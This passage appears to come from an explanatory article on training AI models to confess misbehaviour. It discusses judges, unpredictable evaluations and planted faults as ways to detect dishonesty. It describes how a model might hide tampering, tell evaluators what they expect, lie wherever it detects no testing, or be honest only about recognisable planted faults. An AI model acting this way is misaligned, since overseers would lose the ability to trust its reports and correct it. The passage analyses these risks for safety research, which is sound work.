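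A member of the OpenAI team replied that a model can rarely be certain what it will get away with, so confessing is usually safer. The team was also exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model, and to penalise the model heavily for failing to confess any tampering.

Another reply is that developers can make the evaluation varied and unpredictable. A model that tells evaluators what they expect to hear has to guess what each of them knows, while an honest model can give them all the same report. For instance, one evaluator might have photographs of a bridge's cracked deck and another the records of its steel. The true load limit is consistent with both, but a model that gives a false limit has to make it fit whichever evidence the evaluator has. Reporting the facts could then be easier than imitating the evaluator.

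Suppose developers secretly test the load limits of some bridges. If an AI model can't tell which ones, honesty scores better once the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from repeating a popular false limit. If it can tell, it scores best by lying about the untested bridges. If developers can't test any of the bridges or find other evidence about them, unpredictability may change which false answer the model gives, but it won't make the truth score higher.

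Developers could also plant subtle faults in training tasks and reward the model for reporting them, in the hope that it will also report faults nobody knows about. But a capable model might learn to recognise the planted faults and be honest only about those. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed format of confessions has a related weakness, because a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.
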